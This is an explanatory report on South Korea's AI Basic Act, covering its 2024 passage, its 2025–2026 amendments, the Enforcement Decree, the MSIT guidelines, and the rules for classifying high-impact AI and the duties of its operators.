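# South Korea's AI Basic Act

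## What is the AI Basic Act, and whom does it cover?

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. Its full title refers both to developing AI and to laying a foundation for making it trustworthy. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, after merging 19 bills. It took effect on 22 January 2026 together with its Enforcement Decree, the presidential order that fills in its details.

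Many English texts call the AI Basic Act the AI Framework Act, because the Korean word *gibonbeop* can be translated either way. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "framework" because Korean translation guidelines prescribe it, though its translator notes that "basic" is more literal. A *gibonbeop* usually sets out principles for a field of policy, provides for a national plan and some public bodies, and leaves most of the binding rules to other statutes. The AI Basic Act does this too, but it also imposes duties on companies, with fines for breaking some of them. Its aims, under Article 1, are to protect human rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and make the country more competitive.

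ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a critical analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the Act as a strategy, an industrial policy and a regulatory code in a single statute. ITIF likes the strategy and most of the industrial policy, but worries that a mistake in the regulatory part now hampers the other two.

### What the articles contain

The original Act had 43 articles in six chapters. An amendment promulgated in January 2026 inserted three more, with hyphenated numbers so that the articles after them could keep their numbers. The table follows the English article list of the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), which translates Korean statutes.

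| Chapter | Articles | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–5 | Purpose (1), definitions (2), principles and the state's responsibilities (3), scope (4), relation to other statutes (5) |
| II. Public bodies and planning | 6–12 | AI master plan (6), presidential strategy council and its committees (7–10), AI Policy Center (11), AI Safety Institute (12) |
| III. Technology and industry | 13–26 | Research support (13), standards (14), training data (15), adoption of AI (16), small firms (17), start-ups (18), combining AI with other industries (19), improvement of existing rules (20), skilled staff (21), international cooperation (22), clusters (23), test facilities (24), data centres (25), industry association (26). Inserted: help with the cost of using AI (17-2), AI research institutes (22-2), research institutions for securing AI technology (22-3) |
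| IV. Ethics and trustworthiness | 27–36 | Ethics principles (27), private ethics committees (28), trust policy (29), support for certification (30), transparency (31), safety (32), confirmation of high-impact status (33), duties for high-impact AI (34), impact assessment (35), domestic representative (36) |
| V. Supplementary provisions | 37–41 | Funding (37), surveys and statistics (38), delegation of tasks (39), investigations (40), treatment of certain people as public officials when penalties apply (41) |
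| VI. Penalties | 42–43 | Criminal penalties (42), administrative fines (43) |

By number of articles, the Act is mostly about promoting AI. Chapter III has 14 of the original 43 articles and all three articles inserted since, while the duties that companies worry about take up six, Articles 31 to 36. The article list is already slightly out of date, because 이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, reported in October that another amendment had passed, on sharing the training data that public projects produce.

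### Which rules bind

A company cannot learn what it has to do from the Act alone, because Korean rules come in layers. The National Assembly passes an act, and the president issues a decree under it. The decree binds companies as the act does, provided it stays within what the act delegated. A ministerial notice (*gosi*) ranks below the decree and is binding only where an act or decree has authorized the ministry to settle a point. Guidelines rank lowest. They explain how a ministry reads the rules and have no legal force.

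The rules for very large models are spread across the Act, the decree and government guidance. Article 32 of the Act applies to AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which the Act does not specify. Article 24 of the decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counted over the whole training run, and adds two conditions about how advanced the system is and how much harm it could do. Guidance from the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which drafted the decree and enforces the Act, addresses remaining questions, such as when a company that alters someone else's model takes over the duties.

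The decree is legally binding, unlike the guidelines, which only interpret the law. It sets the threshold for Article 32 and the criteria for which foreign companies need a representative in Korea. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an otherwise careful guide for privacy professionals, wrongly describes both the decree and the guidelines as interpretive and not legally binding.

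The delegation also lets the government change parts of the law without going back to parliament. Article 3, for example, protects the interests of people who have difficulty using AI products, and the decree specifies who they are. In a May 2026 draft, MSIT proposed to count job seekers, farmers, fishers, women returning from career breaks and employees of small firms outside the capital region, according to *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a newsletter from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim.

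MSIT has issued five sets of guidelines, listed in Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026). They cover transparency, the safety of very large models, the test for high-impact AI, the duties of high-impact operators, and impact assessment. Companies have strong reason to follow them because MSIT also enforces the Act. But a court could interpret the Act differently, and MSIT can revise a guideline far more easily than a decree.

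Korean rules on personal information, copyright and telecommunications continue to apply to AI businesses alongside the AI Basic Act, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. A company whose chatbot labels its answers correctly can still break the privacy statute. To keep the number of laws down, ministries are to use the AI Basic Act and existing statutes first and write separate laws only where there is a gap, 서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026) reported in November.

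### Who is who under Article 2

Article 2 defines artificial intelligence broadly, as human mental abilities such as learning, reasoning, perceiving and judging, carried out by electronic means. It defines an "AI system" more narrowly, as a system with some degree of autonomy and adaptability that pursues a given goal by inferring predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment.

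ITIF objects that much ordinary software makes predictions and recommendations, so the definition could cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet. ITIF would limit the term to systems that use machine learning and whose parameters neither the provider nor the user knows. That is a fair reading of the wording, but the breadth has little effect on most companies, because operators have duties only when a system is generative, very large, or used in a sensitive field. The objection matters most in the sensitive fields, where a fairly simple program for scoring loans could count as an AI system and then, because of what it does, as high-impact AI.

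The Act puts its duties on the "AI business operator". The term covers companies, other organisations, individuals and state bodies that do business in the AI industry, and it has two branches:

- An AI developer develops AI and provides it to others.
- An AI service operator offers products or services built on AI that a developer supplies. Translations vary here. "AI deployer", "AI-using business operator" and "AI utilization operator" all stand for the same Korean term.

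Two other roles carry protections but no duties. A user is a person or body that receives an AI product or service. An affected person is someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights are significantly affected by the product or service, whether or not they are a user.

An online shop with no AI model of its own might pay for access to another company's large language model and use it to run a customer service chatbot on its website. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (정 and 이, 2026), a legal column for businesses, gives this shop as the typical case of a service operator. The model company is the developer, and the customer who types a question is the user.

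The shop therefore has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. According to Bizhankook, a Korean business outlet, if company B builds a service on company A's model, the transparency duty is B's. Eichen also assigns the duty to the service operator alone. Shin & Kim's newsletter is less consistent. It assigns the duty to whoever finally delivers the service to the end user, but its film industry example also counts the developer of the underlying technology among the companies that must comply. Delivery to the end user seems the better test, and it also explains why a company like OpenAI or Google, which both develops models and offers them directly to the public, owes the duty for its own chatbot but not for the shop's.

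According to Eichen, "developing" includes modifying a system in a way that significantly affects its performance, so a shop that heavily retrained the model for a new purpose could also become a developer, with both sets of duties. A company that outsources the work may still be the developer if it controls the design closely enough.

The chatbot also doesn't have many affected persons while it only answers questions about deliveries. That would change if the shop offered a service that decided which customers may pay in instalments. Loan screening is one of the fields in which AI can be high-impact, and an applicant rejected by the system might well be an affected person. Article 3 sets out the principle that affected persons should receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind the result, as far as that is technically and reasonably possible.

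A business can be a "user" under the Act, just as a consumer can. In Shin & Kim's film example, a company that sells a service for making actors look younger is an operator, while the studio that buys the service and shows the result in cinemas is a user with no duties under the Act. The same goes for a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora. At a briefing in January 2026, MSIT officials confirmed that broadcasters and online creators fall outside the Act if they only publish what an AI tool produced, as Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation* reported. They also said that a person who builds an image generator as a hobby is not an operator, but becomes one by running and updating it for promotional or commercial purposes.

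It is less clear how the Act covers AI used only inside a company. 정 and 이 write that a firm does not become a service operator just because its staff summarise internal documents with a generative tool. But 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, reported in October that the Federation of Korean Industries wants changes because, in its view, AI for internal use faces the same rules as services for customers. Both may have a point. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists an exemption for purely internal use under the notice and labelling duties, but none under the duties for high-impact AI. A firm that ranks job applicants with AI uses it internally but seriously affects outsiders, and it is hard to tell from the definitions alone whether the firm is "providing" anything to anyone. The uncertainty remained in November 2026, when the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised the Act at an event in Seoul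 for leaving it unclear who owes which duty, according to 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

### Conduct abroad and the defence exclusion

Under Article 4, the Act also covers conduct outside South Korea that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. It therefore covers a model company in California that supplies the shop in Seoul, even if the company has no office or employees in Korea. The wording also covers a small foreign app with some Korean users, though only larger operators must appoint a representative. Enforcing the Act's other requirements against a company with no Korean presence is a separate problem.

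The Act does not apply to AI developed or used *solely* for national defence or security, according to Kang's English summary from February 2025. A presidential decree specifies which military and security systems qualify, but the government has no general power to exempt other AI. On this reading, a translation model that a company sells to both the army and hospitals would stay under the Act. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes an exception for national security systems "or those designated by presidential decree". That wording suggests the decree could exempt other systems too, but Kang's summary is closer to the text.

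No equivalent law yet covers the systems that fall outside the Act. The presidential strategy council decided on 6 November 2026 to pursue a separate law for defence and security, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

### The public bodies

MSIT carries out most of the government's duties under the Act. It drafts the AI master plan every three years, writes the notices and guidelines, answers companies that ask whether their AI is high-impact, and investigates violations.

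The Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which the president chairs, approves the master plan and coordinates the ministries. It was called the National AI Committee until September 2025, when a presidential decree renamed it and enlarged it from 45 members to 50, according to Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025). Under Article 8, if the council recommends a change to a law or system, the ministry in charge must draw up a plan to carry it out. ITIF thinks this effectively makes the council a regulator, and would prefer to leave rules on medical or financial AI to the ministries that know those fields. In November 2026 the council's full-time vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said it would set the direction for ministries to follow when they write or amend their own laws, with the AI Basic Act at the centre (조, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, 2026).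 So far the council seems to coordinate the ministries more than command them, since they still do the drafting.

The AI Safety Institute, under MSIT, studies risks, develops methods for evaluating AI and works with its counterparts abroad. MSIT handles fines and corrective orders. The AI Policy Center, which MSIT designates, gives technical support for the master plan and studies how AI is changing society.

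### The duties in outline

The regulatory part of the Act comes down to four groups of duties.

| Duty | Articles | Who owes it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and labels | 31 | Operators that deliver generative or high-impact AI to users | Telling users beforehand that the service runs on such AI; labelling the output of generative AI, with stricter rules for realistic fakes |
| Safety of very large models | 32 | Chiefly the developers of high-performance AI | Finding and reducing risks over the system's whole life, preparing for incidents, reporting to MSIT |
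| High-impact AI | 33–35 | Developers and service operators | Checking before launch whether the AI is high-impact; if it is, managing risks, explaining results, protecting users, keeping humans in charge and keeping records; making an effort to assess the impact on basic rights |
| Domestic representative | 36 | Large foreign operators with no address or place of business in Korea | Appointing someone in Korea to deal with the government |

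These duties have applied since January 2026, but MSIT is enforcing them lightly for now. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, the ministry will generally hold back investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious social harm. More than one set of duties can apply to the same company. Shin & Kim give the example of a company that develops its own generative AI and uses it to offer loan screening. That company is both a developer and a service operator, and has to meet the rules for both generative and high-impact AI.

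## How did 19 bills become one law, and how has it been changed since?

The first bill for a general AI law reached the National Assembly in July 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. The Assembly passed the law almost four and a half years later, on the second attempt.

### The failed bill of 2023

By early 2023, members of the Assembly elected in 2020 had filed seven AI bills. On 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of the science and ICT committee merged them into one. The merged bill already had much of the present Act's design, with a national plan, a coordinating committee, support for companies and extra duties for AI in sensitive fields. It called such AI "high-risk", the term the EU uses.

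In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, writes that South Korea, Canada and Brazil all modelled their bills on the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI in every sector under one statute. Park thinks this is a mistake because different uses of AI go wrong in different ways. A self-driving car mainly has to be safe, while a program that allocates loans has to be fair and its results have to be explainable, so a single set of duties is too demanding for both.

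The bill's principle of "permit first, regulate later" did not come from Europe. It allowed anyone to research AI and bring it to market, and let the state step in only where AI threatened people's lives, safety or rights, or public order. Supporters wanted to assure companies that they could launch a product even if no law yet mentioned it. Civil society groups objected that regulation would come only after someone had been hurt, and that a person turned down by a hiring program might never learn that a program was involved.

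The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body that can only advise, sided with the critics in July 2023. In an opinion to the Assembly, it asked lawmakers to delete the principle and add an assessment of how AI affects human rights. How much the principle would have changed is debatable, since Korean companies don't generally need a permit to sell software. It would probably have mattered most later, as an argument against any new rule that applied before a product's launch.

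The bill never got past the subcommittee. It lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024, as all pending bills do under the constitution. The dispute over the principle had delayed the bill, which had also become outdated. ChatGPT had been public for only eleven weeks when the subcommittee voted, and the bill contained little on generative AI.

### Nineteen bills and one vote

Members of the Assembly elected in April 2024 began filing AI bills within days of taking their seats. By November there were 19, from both main parties, and the science and ICT committee approved a merged text that month.

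The merged text dropped the 2023 bill's permit-first principle, as the Commission had wanted, and replaced "high-risk" with the milder "high-impact". It added duties for generative AI and for very large models. It also adopted the idea of assessing the impact on people's rights, but only requires operators of high-impact AI to make an effort to do so. Civil society groups had also wanted a list of banned uses, like the one in the EU's law, but the text did not include one.

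On 17 December the text passed the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks the wording of bills and how they fit with other laws. Both parties wanted to pass it quickly but differed over its scope, according to Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*. The newspaper quoted an industry official as saying that there was little resistance because the Act had only basic content, but that the industry would react badly if follow-up policies turned into regulation. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI start-up FortyTwoMaru, wanted the law passed first and questions such as copyright and the right to train on data settled afterwards.

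These comments help explain the compromise. The Assembly could agree on a text because it put off many of the difficult questions. For example, it left the computing threshold for very large models and the choice of exempt military systems to the decree. It also left copyright out of the law.

The Assembly held the final vote on 26 December 2024, during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December. The Assembly overturned it within hours, impeached him on 14 December, and impeached the acting president on 27 December, the day after the AI vote. Of the 300 members, 264 were present for the AI bill, of whom 260 voted for it, one voted against and three abstained.

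Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* describes "overwhelming bipartisan support" despite the turmoil. It helped that the science and ICT committee had approved the text before martial law, so the parties didn't have to negotiate it during the crisis. But that support is better evidence that the parties wanted an AI law than that they agreed on what companies should have to do.

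The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, which is why some texts date it to 2025 and why CSET, introducing its translation, describes the law as "passed in January 2025". The Act was to take effect after one full year, on 22 January 2026. In the English version of its release announcing the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) called this year of preparation a "grace period". The separate grace period on fines began only when the Act took effect.

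### Writing the decree

Some lawmakers thought a year was too short. In April 2025 Hwang Hee, a member of the Democratic Party, filed a bill to postpone the duties on companies by three years. The Assembly did not pass it in time, and the duties began on schedule.

The government changed while MSIT was working on the details. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party became president in June. MSIT, which had argued for the Act under Yoon, therefore wrote the decree under his opponent. Lee's government also wanted to build up the AI industry, so the change of president made less difference than it might have. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, the government put more weight on promotion than on regulation when it presented its first draft of the decree on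 8 September 2025.

More than 80 experts from outside government had worked on that draft, and MSIT reported 74 meetings to collect opinions. An official promised "only the minimum necessary regulations". Under the draft, companies did not have to give notice if they used AI only internally or if a service obviously ran on AI. They could also count meeting a similar duty under another law as compliance with the AI Basic Act.

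MSIT also announced in September that it would guide and correct companies for a time before fining them, but it had not yet decided how long. Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported that by November the ministry had settled on at least a year. This gave companies part of what Hwang's bill would have given them, but on weaker legal ground. A company that leaves a label off an AI-generated picture during the grace period is still breaking the law, even though the ministry is choosing not to fine it, whereas it would have broken no rule if the Assembly had postponed the duties.

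MSIT had planned to publish the formal draft of the decree in October and finish by the end of the year, but it did not open the draft for public comment until 12 November. The 40-day comment period ended on 22 December, leaving one month to consider the comments, complete the decree and put it into force. On 21 January 2026 the government confirmed that the Act, the decree and the rules under it would take effect the next day, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). Companies had known the main points since September, but they had at most a month to study the final wording.

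Before the Act took effect, Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a growing opinion that public debate on amending it should start as soon as it was in force. The argument was that lawmakers had written the Act before they fully understood how fast the technology would develop and how each industry would use it.

### Which amendment took effect when

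On 30 December 2025, a little over three weeks before the Act was due to take effect, the Assembly amended it by passing a text that combined nine bills. According to MLex (2025), the main purpose was to give a legal basis to projects the government had announced since the Act was passed. The amendment also updated the name of the presidential strategy council in the Act.

The amendment was almost entirely about promoting AI and left companies' duties largely unchanged. According to Digital Today, the changes include measures on AI research institutes, public-sector demand for AI, support for start-ups and skilled staff, and better access to AI for vulnerable groups such as people with disabilities.

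This amendment took effect in two stages, on 22 January and 21 July 2026, which is why reports give different dates. Shin & Kim explain that the changes that needed no further rules, such as the reform of the council and the support for skilled staff, applied from 22 January, together with the Act itself. The rest, including the provisions on public-sector use of AI, needed an amended decree. MSIT published a draft of that decree on 21 May, and the decree and the remaining provisions came into force on 21 July. Most of the amendment took effect in the first stage, according to MLex, but the second got more attention in the Korean press. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026), for instance, reported in July that a "follow-up amendment" had just taken effect, six months after the Act.

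The government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026. The second stage began on 21 July because, under Korean rules for counting statutory periods, six full months had to pass first.

| Text | Passed | Promulgated | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Act (No. 20676) | 26 December 2024 | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| Amendment (No. 21311), first stage | 30 December 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
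| Amendment (No. 21311), second stage | 30 December 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| Amendment on training data | By October 2026 | After Cabinet approval on 13 October 2026 | Expected in April 2027 |

Some lists of the Act's versions also show an amendment from October 2025, but MLex calls the December 2025 amendment the first. The October change was most likely technical, because a government reorganisation took effect that month. Laws that reorganise the government usually also correct ministry names in many other statutes.

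The last row of the table covers training data from public projects. Whoever carries out such a project will have to supply the data to AI Hub, a public platform that MSIT has run since 2018 for universities, small firms and others who cannot easily collect their own. There are exceptions for trade secrets, personal information, copyright and national security, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대* (2026). Korean news reports said that the amendment had "passed the Cabinet" on 13 October. The Assembly had already passed it by then, and the Cabinet's approval is the step before promulgation.

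### The revision under way

None of these amendments addressed the questions the Assembly had put off in 2024. MSIT set up a study group of 50 people to consider them at the end of March 2026, two months after the Act took effect. The group has three panels, one for scholars and questions of legal structure, one for industry and one for civil society. Each panel discusses the Act separately, and the whole group then meets to reconcile the results.

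Lawmakers filed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. By 7 August, seven were with the science and ICT committee and the other two were still open for public comment. The table shows eight of the nine.

| Lead sponsor | Party | Filed in 2026 | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Democratic Party | 25 June | Limits on what AI agents may do |
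| Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic Party | 26 June | Freer use of non-personal training data |
| Kim Woo-young | Democratic Party | 8 July | No label for minor edits made with AI |
| Chae Hyun-il | Democratic Party | 21 July | Security checks when public bodies use AI |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power Party | 26 July | Separate labelling duties for developers and service operators |
| Kim Sung-won | People Power Party | 3 August | State control of models that threaten national security |
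| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive Party | Between 22 June and 3 August | AI that manages workers to count as high-impact |
| Not named by 안 | – | Between 22 June and 3 August | Children and teenagers to count as a vulnerable group |

The bills do not follow party lines. Members of all three parties have proposed new duties or controls in some area, and members of the two largest have also proposed lightening or clarifying existing ones. The number of bills is a poor guide to how likely any change is, since ten members are enough to file one. Three of the nine had only ten or eleven sponsors.

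In September a new working group began turning the study group's ideas for the revision into draft articles, as ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026) reported. The group includes experts who go through the text article by article, as well as the heads of the three panels. The organisers wanted the panel heads there because they thought written minutes would not fully convey what people had meant. The group is also looking at the main points of the bills in the Assembly and at newer subjects such as AI agents and "physical AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines).

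The National Information Society Agency, a public body that runs the drafting group for MSIT, is considering having the group write two or more versions of any article on which the panels cannot agree. That would show lawmakers clearly what the dispute is about, but MSIT or the Assembly would have to settle points that the panels could not resolve in six months or more of talks.

Business groups have continued to press the government for changes. At the end of October, the Federation of Korean Industries submitted a list of 19 requests, 박 reported.

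### The framework of 6 November

The AI Basic Act is one of many attempts by Korean lawmakers to regulate or promote AI. Members and the government filed 477 bills that mention AI in about the first 29 months of the present Assembly, up to 19 October 2026. The previous Assembly received 170 in four years, so the monthly rate is now almost five times as high. The presidential strategy council responded on 6 November with a set of principles it calls the Korean AI legislative framework.

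Its main principle is to amend existing statutes and decrees before writing new laws. According to 김, the council left open the possibility of separate laws, besides the planned one on defence and security, where speed matters for the industry, as with AI data centres.

The council wants ministries to clarify existing standards for companies instead of adding duties. But it wants the government to legislate quickly if the misuse of AI becomes a real danger to people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it. 조 quotes the vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, as saying that companies should be able to predict the rules and the public should be able to feel safe.

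The principle on company duties will be harder to apply than the one on new statutes. Jeon's bill on workers, for example, fits the latter because it amends the AI Basic Act rather than creating a new law. But it would put more employers and software firms under the high-impact duties, which the council wants to avoid unless there is a serious and present danger. Trade unions and employers are unlikely to agree on whether AI that assigns shifts and tasks is such a danger.

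The framework also has limited force. The council will help ministries use it as a checklist and will monitor whether they do. The framework cannot stop members of the Assembly from filing their own bills, and members filed all nine of the summer's amendments. Its influence in the Assembly will depend on whether the governing party's members follow it.

### Where the revision stands in December 2026

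MSIT planned to take the study group's results, consult other ministries and go ahead with its reform in the fourth quarter of 2026. As of early December, the ministry does not appear to have published a draft.

A draft published now is very unlikely to become law before 22 January 2027, the earliest date the grace period can end. A government bill normally goes through about 40 days of public comment, then a legal review and Cabinet approval, before it reaches the Assembly. MSIT could save some weeks by asking a friendly member to file the text instead, as Korean ministries often do, but the committee would still have to weigh it against the bills already before it. Companies will therefore probably enter 2027 with their present duties, whatever the drafting group proposes.

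The guidelines could change sooner. MSIT has begun rewriting those on high-impact AI and hopes to publish the new version in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026).

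## When is an AI system high-impact, and what must its operator do?

An AI system is high-impact under Article 2 of the AI Basic Act if it is used in one of the fields the article lists and may significantly affect someone's life, physical safety or basic rights. A film recommender with millions of viewers doesn't qualify, because films are not a listed field. A program that orders bed linen for a hospital may be in a listed field, but it has little effect on anyone's safety or rights.

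A system can be high-impact before it has harmed anyone. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, translates the definition as covering systems that are likely to have a significant impact on people or to pose risks to them.

### The listed fields

The table follows CSET's translation of the Act.

| Field | What the wording covers |
|---|---|
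| Energy | Supply of energy |
| Drinking water | Production processes |
| Health care | Setting up and running systems for providing and using health services |
| Medical devices | Development and use of medical devices, including digital ones |
| Nuclear power | Safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities |
| Biometric data | Analysis of faces, fingerprints, irises, palm veins and the like for criminal investigations or arrests |
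| Decisions about individuals | Judgments or evaluations with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening |
| Transport | Main operation and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems |
| Public services | Decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a service or collecting charges |
| Schools | Assessment of children in early childhood, primary and secondary education |
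| Other | Further fields with a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights, if a presidential decree names them |

The government does not seem to have added any fields by decree. MSIT's guideline on the duties of operators, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, lists only the ten that the Act names.

Some entries are narrow. The biometric data entry covers police using face recognition to find a suspect, but not a shop using it to recognise regular customers. The schools entry stops at secondary education, so it leaves out software that marks university exams.

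The entry on decisions about individuals is much wider, because hiring and loans are only examples. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), a column by the lawyer Lee Geun-woo, argues that the entry could also cover staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting. Lee also warns companies not to look only at their own industry. Most of the listed fields are unrelated to making car parts, but if a car parts maker uses AI to select job applicants, that AI is in a listed field.

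### How serious the effect has to be

For AI in a listed field, the company must then judge how serious the effect could be. The decree and MSIT's guidelines list factors to consider, including what the AI is for, how seriously and how often it could affect people's basic rights, how far the harm could spread, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much a human contributes to the result. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026), a short guide for companies, also recommends recording whether the harm is reversible.

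The decree sets a numerical threshold for very large models but not for any of these factors, so two careful companies could disagree about whether the same system is high-impact.

Lee Geun-woo illustrates the difference with two hiring programs. One corrects typing errors in applicants' CVs, and the other scores and ranks the applicants. Both are used in hiring, but only the ranking program is likely to be high-impact, because it in effect decides who is rejected.

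A human decision-maker can take a system out of the high-impact category only by actually making the decision. According to Lee, giving a manager the final say won't help a company much if the manager simply copies the system's ranking. A process in which a person can only press an approval button might even hurt the company, because it leaves a record showing that the human check was a formality.

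A medical AI system may count as high-impact even when a person exercises real judgment over the decision. MSIT's guideline on duties uses a hypothetical system that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays to show how a company might explain an AI's results. The system only assists doctors, who make the diagnosis, but the guideline treats a question about its results as a request concerning high-impact AI. That seems right, since a doctor who trusts a wrong reading may miss the disease.

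MSIT excludes AI used as a tool for research and development from the high-impact category, but according to 박, drug companies find it hard to tell whether programs that search for drug candidates or predict toxicity qualify for this exemption. A tool's status could also change as it matures. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) assessed a program from Seoul National University that shows which genes raise a person's risk of type 2 diabetes. The program looks like a research tool as long as scientists use it to study genetic data, but it would probably be high-impact AI if doctors used it to decide who needs closer monitoring or early medication.

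### The operator's review and the request to MSIT

Article 33 requires an operator to check whether its AI is high-impact before offering the product or service. The operator may also ask MSIT for confirmation, but doing so is optional.

1. The company lists its AI systems and compares each use with the ten fields.
2. If a use falls within a field, the company judges how serious the effect could be.
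3. It writes down its reasons, even if it concludes that the AI is not high-impact. Lee Geun-woo says companies often miss this step, and without a record they can't prove that they did the review.
4. If it is still unsure, it can get free advice from the help desk that MSIT runs with specialist agencies. The help desk doesn't decide the question for it.
5. It can then ask MSIT for formal confirmation online, attaching an overview of the product and one of the training data. MSIT wants companies to reach their own view first and to ask only if they need more certainty.
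6. MSIT decides whether the AI is high-impact and replies.

Lee warns that MSIT takes considerable time to answer a request to confirm whether an AI system is high-impact, and that companies should allow for this when they plan a launch. MSIT appears to have 30 days to reply, with one possible 30-day extension, so a cautious company would allow two months. A company that already considers its AI high-impact can skip the request and start meeting its duties.

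The July 2026 amendment created a procedure for confirming AI products that public bodies buy. 정 and 이 point out that this procedure is separate from the similar-sounding request under Article 33.

This arrangement relies heavily on companies' honesty. A company takes on a set of duties if it classifies its own AI as high-impact, but otherwise it only has to keep a record of its reasons, which MSIT may never ask to see. The sanction for breaking the rules on high-impact AI is a corrective order, according to Shin & Kim. A fine can follow if the company disobeys the order.

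MSIT does not appear to have published a list of actual products that qualify as high-impact, or its replies to requests for confirmation. Its guideline on duties offers only hints. It contains a model set of documents for a hiring system, and it cites the Korean company Genesis Lab, which sells an AI system for assessing video interviews, as an example of good practice with users. But it also cites Notion's writing assistant and Naver's chatbot, which nobody would normally call high-impact, so a product's appearance in the guideline doesn't show how MSIT would classify it.

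### What Article 34 requires

Operators of high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the product uses it. Article 34 requires them to have plans for managing risk, explaining results, and protecting users, to keep the AI under human oversight, and to keep documentation. The presidential strategy council can add other duties.

The Act states these duties briefly, and only some of the details are binding. Article 27 of the decree is binding and covers what an operator must publish, how long it must keep records, and how developers and service operators share the work. MSIT can set out further details in a ministerial notice, but Article 34 of the Act only lets it *recommend* that companies follow them. The notice was still unfinished in late October 2026, although MSIT had published a draft in March, as 박 reported. MSIT's guideline already uses that notice to explain the duties article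 by article, so companies have detailed instructions, few of which are binding.

**Risk management.** The operator looks for risks at every stage from the system's design to its withdrawal. It estimates how severe and how likely each risk is, then decides whether to remove, reduce, monitor or accept it. Later it checks whether the measure worked. MSIT's guideline presents one way to compare the risks of general-purpose AI, from a Korean standards body, the Telecommunications Technology Association. The company scores each risk from 1 to 3 on three measures: how far the system departs from its goals and from human values, how soon the harm could appear, and how widely it could spread. It then multiplies the three scores to get a result between 1 and 27.

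The operator must also put someone in charge of risk. MSIT accepts that in a smaller company this person may have another job, but wants the role to be as independent as possible from the developers. It expects operators above a certain size to have an independent internal team or an outside body check their work.

**Explanation.** As far as technically possible, the operator must be able to explain the final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. It doesn't have to explain every output equally well. MSIT suggests explaining individual decisions that materially affect someone's rights, and giving a general account of the system for minor outputs.

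In the X-ray example, the company tells the person who asks that the AI found an abnormal shadow in a particular part of the image. It explains that the pattern resembled the pneumonia cases in the training data, that the program is less accurate for rare diseases, and that a doctor has to make the diagnosis. The developer decides how much information about the training data to share with service operators and users.

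**User protection.** During development, the operator must collect data lawfully, design the system to withstand attacks and keep testing it. Once the system is in use, the operator must monitor it for problems, collect complaints and plan how to compensate users who are harmed. The guideline recognises that people other than the user may be at risk. For example, if AI at a nuclear plant fails, it endangers nearby residents more than the plant operator who bought it. MSIT therefore wants companies to consider affected persons too when designing these protections, although it concedes that this goes beyond the wording of the Act.

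**Documentation.** The operator must record what it did under the other four duties and keep the evidence for five years. MSIT provides a standard form but also accepts references to the operator's existing documents.

Operators must also publish, at their offices or on their websites, the main points of the risk management and explanation plans, the user protection plan, and the name and contact details of the person who oversees the AI. They can leave out trade secrets.

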